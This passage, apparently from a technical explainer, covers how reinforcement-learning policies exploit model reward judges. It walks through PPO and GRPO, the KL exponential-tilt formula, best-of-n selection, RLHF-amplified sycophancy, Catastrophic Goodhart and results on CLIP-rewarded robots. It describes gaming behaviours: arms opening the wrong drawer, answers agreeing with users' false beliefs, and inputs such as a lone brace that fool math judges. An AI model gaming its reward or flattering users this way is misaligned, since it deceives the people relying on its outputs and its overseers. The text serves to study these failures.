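# Exploitation of language-model and vision-language-model reward judges by the policies trained against them

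## What is a model judge, and what counts as exploiting it?

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy attempts a task and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm then changes the policy to make behavior that earned high rewards more likely. The policy may be a robot controller, a game agent, an image generator or a language model. The reward has usually come from a formula that an engineer wrote for the task, or from people who scored the attempts. Increasingly, it comes from a model judge, or judge for short, which is another neural network that learned about pictures and language from large collections of data and can compare what the policy did with an instruction in plain English.

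Judges make mistakes, and the training algorithm reinforces high-scoring outputs whether or not they deserve their scores. A policy trained extensively against a judge might therefore get better at the task, at producing outputs the judge scores too highly, or both.

### One training loop

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to follow the instruction "open the middle drawer" on a cabinet with three drawers. Their starting policy was trained with supervised learning and opened the middle drawer in about 17% of attempts.

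A rollout is one complete attempt. Here it lasts 300 simulator steps, during which the policy receives images from two cameras and issues 75 short bursts of movement. A separate camera films the scene for the judge. The judge receives the instruction and eight evenly spaced frames from that film, and returns its estimate of the probability that the robot has succeeded by the last frame. That estimate is the reward for the whole rollout. After 126 rollouts, the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make movements from high-scoring rollouts more likely and movements from low-scoring ones less likely. The adjusted policy then produces the next 126 rollouts. A training run consists of 40 such rounds, or 5,040 scored rollouts, and the judge's weights stay fixed throughout.

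The loop is the same with a language model, but the numbers are bigger. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) had a small model answer 32 mathematics problems at a time, eight times each, for 300 updates. A judge scored all 76,800 answers, so no human had to read them.

The robot experiment used proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. PPO collects a batch of rollouts and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better things went from that point on than expected. The expectation comes from a second network, the value function, which trains alongside the policy. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Because a single batch can be misleading, PPO tracks the ratio between an action's new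 and old probability and removes the incentive to push it outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. This limits each update, but many small updates can still take the policy far from where it began. Many set-ups therefore also subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the starting policy.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value function. The policy produces a group of answers to the same question, and the group itself supplies the expectation. An answer with reward *r* gets the advantage

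(*r* − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

so only its standing among its siblings matters. Suppose the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight. That answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge accepts four of the eight, each of the four gets about 0.9. And if it accepts all or none, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the rewards teach the policy nothing on that question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sums up the effect: the model grows more like the answers that received a "correct" mark and less like the others. Whether those answers deserved the mark doesn't enter into it.

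### Two kinds of judge

The older and simpler kind is the similarity judge. The standard example is OpenAI's CLIP, described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two separate encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector, or embedding), and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length. For each batch of *N* images and their *N* captions, training raises the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lowers that of the *N*² − *N* mismatched pairs, so that the vectors for an image and its true caption end up close together. *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (2025) reports that CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

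"Similarity" here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (text vector · image vector) / (length of text vector × length of image vector).

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this number directly as a reward. They wrote a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", embedded it once, embedded pictures of a simulated humanoid as it moved, and rewarded the policy for pictures close to the sentence. The formula measures how well a picture matches the text, not whether the task has been completed. For the drawer task, the reward would depend on how far the word "middle" shifts the text vector, which no engineer sets by hand.

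A chat-model judge is a generative model that receives a prompt and writes back a verdict or a score. A typical example is RoboReward, a judge for robots that Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (*RoboReward*, 2026) built by fine-tuning a general vision-language model with eight billion parameters on 45,000 scored robot episodes. Under its prompt, which *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reproduces, the model scores progress from 1 to 5 based on the final state in the video. A 1 means no change relevant to the goal, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement or more than one requirement still unmet, and a 5 means that the final state satisfies every requirement. The task description comes at the end of the prompt.

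*Robometer* (2026) presents a similar judge, which was the main one used in the drawer experiment. Like RoboReward, it builds on a vision-language model, but it outputs numerical estimates of progress and success instead of a mark. In mathematics, the prompt usually contains a reference answer, and the judge decides whether the policy's answer agrees with it. A simple string comparison is sometimes enough, but correct answers come in many forms, and rule-based checks miss some of them.

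Model judges are appealing because they can replace hand-written reward functions and human labelling. A formula for "sitting in a lotus position" would be hard to write in terms of joint angles, but Rocamonde and colleagues needed only one sentence to describe the task to a model. For real robots, Lee and colleagues describe the alternatives as people labelling episodes by hand or reward functions that break easily and take long trial and error to tune. It would be impractical to do many training runs if a person had to watch all 5,040 attempts in each one.

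A convenient judge can still be inaccurate. Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models as robot judges and found none that did well across all tasks. A judge that is accurate on a fixed set of videos may also become unreliable when a policy trains against its score. In *VLM-RM*, a plain-language account of the humanoid work, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) named robustness to optimization pressure as the first major open question about the method.

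### What the policy controls

A policy can get three sorts of thing mis-scored, and it has a very different grip on each.

An image generator controls every pixel the judge receives. If an odd texture raises the score, no physical constraint prevents the generator from producing it.

A robot controller has much less freedom. The judge scores a trajectory, the sequence of states that the robot and its surroundings pass through, but receives it only as video frames. The policy sends motor commands, physics determines what happens, and a camera records the result, which the policy cannot edit. In the drawer experiment, the policy could not add an open drawer to the video, but it still had a fair amount of freedom to choose which drawer to pull, where the arm stood at the end, and what the scene looked like at the eight moments that the judge sampled.

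A language model controls every word of its answer, and when the judge is a chat model, those words go into the judge's prompt next to the grading instructions. An answer can therefore affect the verdict in ways unrelated to solving the problem. Lyu and colleagues study judges that accept a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. In the usual set-up, the policy cannot change the question, the reference answer or the judge's weights.

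### Four ways for training to go wrong

When training a policy against a judge gives a bad result, the cause is often more ordinary than reward hacking. The drawer task makes the differences between these causes fairly clear.

If the judge gives the arm a 5 for opening the middle drawer and then a 3 for an identical attempt, the difference is noise. Random error slows learning because it takes more rollouts to find out which attempts were better, but the policy can't exploit it, since no way of moving the arm reliably earns the higher score. Error that looks random can sometimes be exploited, though. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines judges whose reward for the same trajectory changes when someone paraphrases the instruction. Across many wordings, these changes look like noise, but a training run that uses only one wording gets that wording's error every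 time. If that error favours some movements over others, a policy can learn to make those movements.

A judge may instead give a shut cabinet and an open drawer about the same score. It is then too weak to teach the task, and the arm stays about as bad as it was. Rocamonde and colleagues seem to have had this problem with their humanoid, which learned to kneel and do the splits but never learned to cross its arms. They suspected that CLIP could not tell crossed arms from ordinary standing. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), a paper on training robot policies, describes what a useful judge needs in terms of precision (the share of accepted attempts that succeeded) and recall (the share of successful attempts that were accepted). Low recall leaves the policy with too little signal to learn from, but low precision is more dangerous because the updates then reinforce failures.

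Even a perfect judge can reward behavior the user didn't want if the instruction is incomplete. Suppose a user types "open a drawer" but wants the middle one, and the arm opens the upper one. The judge is right to give full marks, because the instruction left out what the user wanted. Rocamonde and colleagues expect this risk to grow for complicated tasks that don't fit into one prompt, and a better judge doesn't remove it. Other cases are borderline. If the instruction is "open the middle drawer" and the arm opens both the middle and upper drawers, it is unclear whether the judge is wrong to score this as a success, since the instruction never said to leave the others shut. Luo and colleagues handled this by counting both the attempts that opened the wrong drawer and failed the task, and all attempts that opened the wrong drawer, regardless of outcome.

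Exploitation, unlike all of these, is an increase, caused by optimization, in outputs that the judge scores well and an independent check does not. In the drawer example, the instruction is clear and the judge distinguishes most failures from successes, but it scores an attempt that opens the *upper* drawer about as highly as one that opens the middle drawer. Such attempts are a minority before training and become more common afterward because they received high scores.

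Exploitation requires a rise in false positives during training, because every judge wrongly accepts some of the starting policy's failures. *Robometer* shows RoboReward still reporting high progress after a robot has dropped the marker it was carrying to a pen holder. That is an error, but a single video can't show exploitation. Lyu and colleagues measure how often the judge accepts each type of wrong answer before training, and count exploitation only when that share rises at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive tests.

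The condition "brought about by optimization" also matters, and it is harder to establish. An arm that becomes generally more active might open more drawers, including wrong ones, whatever the reward. So Luo and colleagues also trained the same starting policy with the same algorithm, using the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward. If the policy opens wrong drawers when trained on the judge's reward but not in this control, the judge's reward caused those errors.

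*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), uses *r*\* for the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and *r̃* for the proxy reward, the score that training raises. The proxy gap is *r*\* − *r̃*. The survey cites a narrower formal definition, under which reward hacking happens only when optimizing the proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective. That is too strict for the drawer case, where the arm opened both the middle drawer and the wrong drawer more often after training. The strict condition resembles overoptimization, the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while real performance falls, but exploitation can begin well before that. The policy also doesn't need to know that a judge exists, because it can learn to exploit one through trial and error.

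### Checking the judge against something else

A training curve of the judge's score cannot reveal exploitation, because the score rises both when the policy improves and when it receives higher scores than its outputs deserve. Telling the two apart requires a reference measure, a check on the outputs that is not used in the reward.

In simulation, the best check on a judge is the state of the simulator. Luo and colleagues count a success when the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open, and a wrong-drawer failure when the task fails and the upper drawer has opened more than 20 mm further. The judge is not given these measurements. For mathematics, Lyu and colleagues use a rule-based checker that compares the final answer with the reference. When they audited 200 responses by hand, the checker agreed with the human reading on 195, and the other five were correct answers that the policy had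 not put in the expected box. Rocamonde and colleagues had no formula for most of their humanoid's poses, so one of them labelled the trajectories by eye. They admit that this protocol is very basic and might be biased.

A reference measure also detects only what its designers thought to count. If Luo and colleagues had logged only task success, their reference would have shown the arm improving.

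Sometimes there is no simulator state or rule to check against and human labels cost too much, as with the quality of an essay or the look of a picture. Experimenters then often use a second, stronger model, whose score some papers call "gold". This is workable but less reliable. If both models learned from similar data, they may share some errors, and an output that both overrate will be recorded as a real improvement. The stronger model can also underrate good work, which makes a real gain look like exploitation.

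## Why does optimization find a judge's mistakes?

Training reinforces outputs that the judge scores highly, whether or not they deserve it, so it amplifies the judge's mistakes without a deliberate search for them. When training includes a KL penalty, a formula gives the size of this effect.

### The formula

Training with a KL penalty tries to maximize

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy, π is the trained policy and β sets the weight of the penalty. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small β lets it move far. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximizes this objective:

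π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β) / *Z*.

Here *y* is an output, *r*(*y*) is the judge's score for it, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt.

The proof takes a few lines. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)) over the outputs of π. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

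*r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*) / π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*.

Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β log *Z* − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice of π is π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories instead of single answers.

The formula doesn't include true quality, so it multiplies the probabilities of two outputs with the same score by the same factor, even if one solves the task and the other only looks as if it does. As β shrinks towards zero, the tilt puts all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse onto a few outputs would happen even with a perfect reward, which is a reason to have the penalty.

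### A mistake only has to beat the average

When optimization is weak (β is large), exp(*r*/β) is close to 1 + *r*/β. The share of rollouts with a given outcome then changes by a factor of roughly

1 + (mean score of that outcome − mean score of all rollouts) / β.

An outcome therefore becomes more frequent when its mean score is above the mean of the rollouts it competes with, even if genuine successes score higher. When the starting policy is weak, the rollouts' mean score is low because most attempts are obvious failures.

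Some invented numbers show how this plays out. Suppose a robot opens the requested drawer in 10% of attempts and the judge scores those attempts 0.8. In another 10% it opens a different drawer and fails the task (a wrong-object failure), and the judge scores those 0.7. In the remaining 80% it achieves nothing much and gets 0.2. The mean score is 0.31. Applying the formula gives these shares:

| β | Success (scores 0.8) | Wrong-object failure (scores 0.7) | Other failure (scores 0.2) | Mean score |
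|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 16% | 14% | 70% | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% | almost 0 | 0.79 |

The judge in this example ranks all three outcomes correctly, yet wrong-object failures triple by the time β reaches 0.2. This exploitation is easy to miss because success also rises, from 10% to 50%.

The policy's mean score also rises during training, so an outcome needs a higher score to keep becoming more common. Wrong-object failures peak at about 31%, when the mean reaches 0.7, and then give way to successes. If the judge ranks outcomes correctly, enough optimization therefore eventually reverses the increase in these failures. But in this example, β has to fall below about 0.045 before they are rarer than they were at the start, and the reversal depends on a 0.1 difference in score holding for every wrong drawer and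 camera angle.

If the two scores are swapped, so that the judge gives 0.7 to success and 0.8 to wrong-object failure, success first rises from 10% to 30% at β = 0.2, because it still scores much higher than the 80% of attempts that achieve nothing. It then falls to 12% at β = 0.05, where wrong-object failures make up 88%, and to below 1% at β = 0.02. This is classical overoptimization. The judge's mean score does not reveal it, because success and wrong-object failure started with equal shares, so the mean goes through the same values in both versions of the example (0.31, 0.37, 0.65, 0.79).

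Luo and colleagues describe hidden exploitation and classical overoptimization as two regimes of this one formula, which they used to predict what their robots would learn. They also explain why "the rollouts it competes with" must be identified carefully. A policy can't always trade any outcome for any other, so the same judge and scores can lead to different results depending on what the policy can vary. Suppose the robot in the example can't turn its idle attempts into anything better, and training can only change which drawer it pulls in the other 20%. Wrong-object failures then compete only with successes, and with the original scores and β = 0.2, they fall from 10% to about 8%.

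### Best-of-*n*: the same pressure without training

Best-of-*n* selection can exploit a judge's mistakes without changing the policy's weights. The policy produces *n* outputs, the judge scores them all, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability of each output. If *F* is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than output *y*, and *F*⁻ is the chance that it scores lower, best-of-*n* returns *y* with probability *F*ⁿ − (*F*⁻)ⁿ.

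In the drawer example, best-of-*n* returns an idle attempt only if all *n* samples are idle, which has probability 0.8ⁿ. It returns a wrong-object failure if no sample succeeds and at least one opens a wrong drawer, which has probability 0.9ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ. Choosing the best of 7 therefore gives about 52% successes, 27% wrong-object failures and 21% idle attempts. Choosing the best of 20 gives about 88%, 11% and 1%. These shares are close to those the tilt produced at β = 0.2 and β = 0.05.

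The match isn't specific to these numbers. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) compares how often best-of-*n* and the best possible policy at the same KL divergence beat the starting policy, and their win rates never differ by more than one percentage point. However, best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference whether a wrong drawer gets 0.7 or 0.79, while the tilt also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

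Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-*n* from the starting policy is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, a formula that papers often quote as the exact value. For best-of-20 in the drawer example, the formula gives 2.05 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural), and the true value is 1.87. The gap can be much bigger. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-*n* both to improve a language model and to overoptimize it, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimization pressure on the judge.

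Selection also produces a winner's curse, meaning that the top score tends to be an overestimate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses this in language models, and *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports it for robot policies. In the robot experiments, the winner was increasingly likely to have too high a score as the number of candidates grew. Picking a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores, helped only modestly.

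### Sycophancy as a test case

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's mistaken belief. It often gets worse after training on human preferences, where the judge is a reward model, a network fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain the increase with the tilt formula. Let *p* be the share of the starting policy's answers to a question that agree with the user's false belief. Training to the optimum changes this share by

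*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*,

where *m*₁ is the average of exp(*r*/β) over agreeing answers and *m*₀ is the same average over answers that correct the user. Under weak optimization, the sign depends only on which group has the higher mean score. Under strong optimization the top scores dominate, so a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can reverse the direction even if agreement scores worse on average.

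Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement by adding a false hint from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer, to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The answers that went along with the mistake got the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then ran best-of-*n* with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Sycophancy rose with *n* on questions where the reward model had favored agreement and fell on those where it had favored correction.

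That is decent evidence for the mechanism, particularly because the scores used to make the prediction came from a different model's answers. It is weaker evidence about training, where the paper shows only that a checkpoint trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the model before PPO. That result fits the theory but would fit others as well.

Shapira and colleagues trace the error to human labelers. If labelers prefer agreeable answers to corrective ones, a reward model that fits their choices accurately will inherit the preference. The researchers also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops sycophancy from rising, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of every agreeing answer. Applying the penalty requires a second model to detect agreement, and they acknowledge that a policy trained against that detector might exploit its errors.

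### When a KL penalty protects, and when it cannot

So far the errors have belonged to recognizable kinds of output, like opening a wrong drawer or agreeing with the user. Consider instead an error that is fixed for each output but has nothing to do with its quality. Gao and colleagues work out the case where quality and error both follow a bell curve. Of any gain in score, the fraction

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

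is real, on average, and the rest is error. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. This is disappointing but harmless, because quality never goes down. Gao and colleagues measured quality that did go down under strong optimization, so their judges' errors can't all have been of this kind.

Extreme errors can break the assumption. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They consider a heavy-tailed *X*, meaning that the probability of an error above *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. They prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting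 policy, without gaining any true value.

A policy can exploit a judge's mistakes by giving a tiny amount of extra probability to enormous errors. In an invented example, the judge's error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³. If the policy raises the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the average score rises by at least 1, with a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.013 nats. Raising the probability of errors above a million to one in a million also adds at least 1 but requires only about 0.00003 nats, so larger errors give the same gain with less change to the policy. If the probability of an error above *t* is instead exp(−*t*), which is light-tailed, the same gain requires about 1 nat at either threshold, because huge errors are so rare that making them even slightly common is a drastic change.

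When the error has light tails, a small KL divergence permits only a small gain in score from error. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Scores of random token strings were also consistent with light tails, though less clearly for the larger model. They then ran an automated search for strings that the larger model overrates. A policy that used the best of these strings in 1% of its responses would move 13 nats from the chat model and gain only 0.026 in average score. They couldn't search all possible strings, so there might be one that the model overrates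 more.

Kwa and colleagues note that the catastrophe can't occur when the score is bounded. This covers most judges of images and robots, whose similarities, probabilities and marks all have upper limits. A bound also limits how much the tilt can raise the probability of any single output. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the tilt multiplies that probability by at most exp(1/β), which is about 148 at β = 0.2, so a mistake that the policy makes once in a million attempts would remain very rare. At β = 0.05 the limit is nearly 500 million, which is too high to give any practical protection.

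Bounding scores or adding a KL penalty helps little when the judge moderately overrates a common output. In the drawer example, wrong-object failures start at 10% and get unremarkable scores, yet they triple under a KL penalty with β = 0.2. Kwa and colleagues suspect that real reward models fail in a related way, through error that depends on the true value. In their example, the true value follows a bell curve around 0, and the judge is exactly right except when the true value lies between −1 and 1. There it adds light-tailed noise that averages zero but has a wider spread than the true value. Nearly all of the very highest scores then go to middling outputs that happened to get large positive noise, so as the score cutoff rises, the average true value of the outputs that pass it ends up no higher than 1. If the noise had the same distribution for every output, that average would keep rising.

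### What a theorem about all policies implies for one judge

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy reward is completely safe to optimize. They call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies where the second has a higher average proxy reward than the first but a lower average true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

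One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards just the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen loses information but never reverses the owner's preferences. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite.

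The main theorem allows only two kinds of unhackable proxy on any set of policies that includes all small adjustments to some policy's action probabilities, such as the set of all policies. One kind gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless, and the other ranks all policies in exactly the same order as the true reward. A simplified version of the argument uses coin flips. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on which policy is best and which is worst. Flipping a weighted coin before each episode to choose between these two can give a policy of any value in between, so the mixtures form a scale. If the proxy and the true reward place a third policy at different points on the scale, then a mixture from between those points is better than the third policy on one measure and worse on the other.

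A judge can therefore rank individual outcomes correctly and still give a worse policy a higher average score. In the first version of the drawer example, the judge scores every success above every wrong-object failure. But a policy that always opens the wrong drawer averages 0.7 and never succeeds, while a policy that succeeds in 20% of attempts and is idle otherwise averages only 0.32.

Under the theorem, nearly every realistic judge is hackable, including very good ones, so it can't help anyone choose between two judges. It also doesn't give the size of the loss or the probability that training will find the bad policy. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict. The definition counts a policy with a low score and a high true value as a problem, although training is unlikely to move towards one. They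 also assume a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A judge of whole videos meets the assumption about reward only if the state includes the history.

The result is more hopeful for a finite list of policies, where there is nearly always some useful unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result with a corrected condition, which excludes lists where the policies differ along only one dimension of behavior. But the fact that such a proxy exists is no evidence that a given judge is one.

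*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead calls a proxy hackable only if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the starting policy. Under this definition, the drawer judge with the swapped scores is hackable, but the one that scores success highest is not, even though wrong-object failures triple during optimization.

### Which mistakes a real policy can reach

The tilt formula describes an ideal policy that can take on any distribution over outputs. A real policy learns only from the outputs it samples. If an exploit never appears in a rollout, the judge never scores it and the algorithm cannot reinforce it.

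The starting policy's habits strongly affect how much it learns to exploit the judge's error, even in the ideal formula. In the drawer example with the swapped scores, where wrong-object failures score highest, suppose the starting policy opens a wrong drawer once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in ten. At β = 0.05, wrong-drawer failures now make up less than 1% of attempts, and the success rate is 99%. The judge's error is as bad as before, but the policy rarely triggers it. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) in the sycophancy formula has the same effect, because training has little to amplify when a model almost never agrees with false claims.

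Sampling makes the dependence sharper, because a training run either comes across a rare exploit or doesn't, whereas the formula multiplies small probabilities smoothly. If a behavior's probability stays at one in 100,000 throughout training, it has about a 5% chance of appearing in the 5,040 rollouts of Luo and colleagues' robot runs, and a slightly better than even chance in the 76,800 answers of Lyu and colleagues' mathematics runs. A single appearance can strongly affect training, because GRPO gives a large advantage to an answer that is the only one accepted in its group. Two runs with the same judge and starting policy could therefore differ by luck in whether they learn the exploit.

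Training can also make errors reachable that were out of reach at the start. An update changes network weights that affect many behaviors besides the one that earned the reward. A robot rewarded for half-opening the wrong drawer may begin to open it fully, which it never did before. Luo and colleagues treat the tilt as a first-order description when training changes the whole network, because such training "also creates new behavior". Skalse and colleagues add that improvements in reinforcement learning can be sudden, so a long stretch of good behavior doesn't rule out a nearby exploit.

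The formula also needs a value for β, and many training runs have no explicit KL penalty. Luo and colleagues instead chose the β at which tilting the starting rollouts would raise the score as much as training did. Gao and colleagues give some support for treating a penalty and a shorter run as interchangeable. In their experiments, the penalty affected the reference score much as stopping early did, although they warn that this may depend on the settings.

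Skalse and colleagues suggest measuring hackability in proportion to the chance that training encounters the bad policies, which would require knowing the policy as well as the judge. Lyu and colleagues' exposure score is a simple version of this measure. It multiplies how often the starting policy produces a flawed pattern by how often the judge accepts that pattern.

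## Do agents exploit CLIP-style similarity scores?

Agents sometimes exploit similarity scores. Game agents and simulated robot arms have settled into behavior that a similarity judge scores too highly. But some well-known failures seem to happen because the judge can't distinguish two poses, rather than because the agent exploits it. In one set of experiments, the true reward rose with the judge's score throughout training. Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Newer robot judges such as RoboReward and Robometer use generative models instead of comparing two embeddings.

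### The humanoid experiments

Rocamonde and colleagues rewarded their humanoid for CLIP similarity at every step. Each training run lasted 10 million steps, split into 100-step episodes, so each policy had about 100,000 episodes to find images that scored highly. The researchers trained with four random seeds and kept the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward. One of them watched 100 episodes from that checkpoint and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it.

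The humanoid succeeded in every episode at kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes, and it never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg.

The rater saw the highest-scoring checkpoint, so if a policy had started to trade good poses for bad ones with higher scores, the rater would have seen the bad poses. This didn't happen in the five successful tasks. The results are weaker evidence that training works reliably, because one good run out of four is enough to produce a 100% success rate.

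The method's success depended heavily on how the simulator looked. With the simulator's original colors, the humanoid knelt in 36% of episodes. More realistic colors raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera pointing slightly downward raised it to 100%. Appearance also mattered in a simpler test, in which an agent had to drive a car up a hill. CLIP's score peaked in roughly the right place, but the agent learned the task only after the researchers added textures to the car and the hill. They suspect that CLIP works better on pictures that resemble its training data.

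Cosine similarity responds to everything in a picture, including things that have nothing to do with the task. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to remove some of this with goal-baseline regularization. It needs a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let **g** be the embedding of the goal sentence, **b** the embedding of the baseline sentence and **s** the embedding of the picture, all scaled to length 1. The reward is

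1 − ½ ‖α proj(**s**) + (1 − α)**s** − **g**‖²,

where proj(**s**) is the point nearest to **s** on the line through **b** and **g**, and α sets the strength of the regularization. At α = 0 this is ordinary cosine similarity, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. At α = 1, only the picture's position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" counts, and changes at right angles to that line no longer affect the reward.

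In principle, this leaves a policy fewer ways to raise its score without kneeling. It doesn't help when an image moves along the line for the wrong reason. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the line may also miss information the task needs, so they use values of α between 0 and 1. Regularization brought the score closer to human labels for kneeling, particularly with small encoders, but the humanoid didn't need it to succeed in the tasks above.

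They also compared four encoders on the kneeling task, with two random seeds each. The three smaller encoders produced policies that never knelt, and the largest produced one that always did. The researchers had also measured each judge on a fixed set of pictures that one of them had labelled as kneeling or not. They used EPIC distance, which for a task of this kind is

√((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's score and the label. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for no correlation. It improved smoothly with the size of the encoder, without any jump to match the one in the trained policies. A fixed test set therefore ranked the judges correctly but gave no warning of where training would start to work.

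The pictures in that set came from a policy trained against the largest encoder. A smaller encoder might have overrated other poses. A policy trained against that encoder would have found them, but this set would not contain them.

### Blind or fooled?

The poses may have failed for different reasons. Rocamonde and colleagues think this humanoid may be physically unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round. They also suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. If they are right, the two arm poses failed because CLIP was a weak judge, not because the policy exploited it. A small amount of goal-baseline regularization made no visible difference on the failed tasks, and larger amounts made the results worse.

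A researcher could check this explanation fairly easily by posing the humanoid with its arms properly crossed, scoring the image, and comparing that score with the scores of images the trained policy produced. If crossed arms scored clearly higher, the judge would be rewarding the correct pose and the policy would have failed to find it. Nearly equal scores would confirm that CLIP doesn't distinguish between the two poses. If the learned pose scored higher, the policy would have found a false positive. Rocamonde and colleagues don't report such a comparison for this task or for the policies that never knelt under the smaller encoders, so exploitation remains possible in both cases.

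They call their method "remarkably robust" as long as the encoder is large enough, but leave robustness against optimization pressure to future work. Their five perfect scores are evidence that a policy can train against a large CLIP model for a long time without going wrong. But the scores cover poses that a single picture shows clearly, which must be close to the easiest case for a similarity judge. The humanoid also can't write misleading words into the picture, as an image generator can.

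A student course project illustrates the difference between an uninformative judge and an exploitable one, though it is minor evidence, with few runs and one main robot task. In a small grid world, a CLIP judge gave all the wrong squares nearly the same score, and the agent learned nothing. In the robot task, a chat-model judge could track sideways movement but judged depth poorly. The policy learned to line up the gripper with the target from the camera's point of view, usually without reaching it. The chat-model judge's error was exploitable because its scores were more informative than the CLIP judge's.

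### Turning similarity into a yes-or-no reward

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents in a simulated house, where they had to find, lift and move objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where they had to open apps. The judge was an unmodified CLIP-style model, but the reward was not the raw similarity. The judge compared each picture with the requested goal and with a list of other goals, called negatives, such as opening a different app. A softmax then turned the similarities into a probability:

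*p* = exp(*c* / τ) / sum of exp(*c*′ / τ) over all goals on the list.

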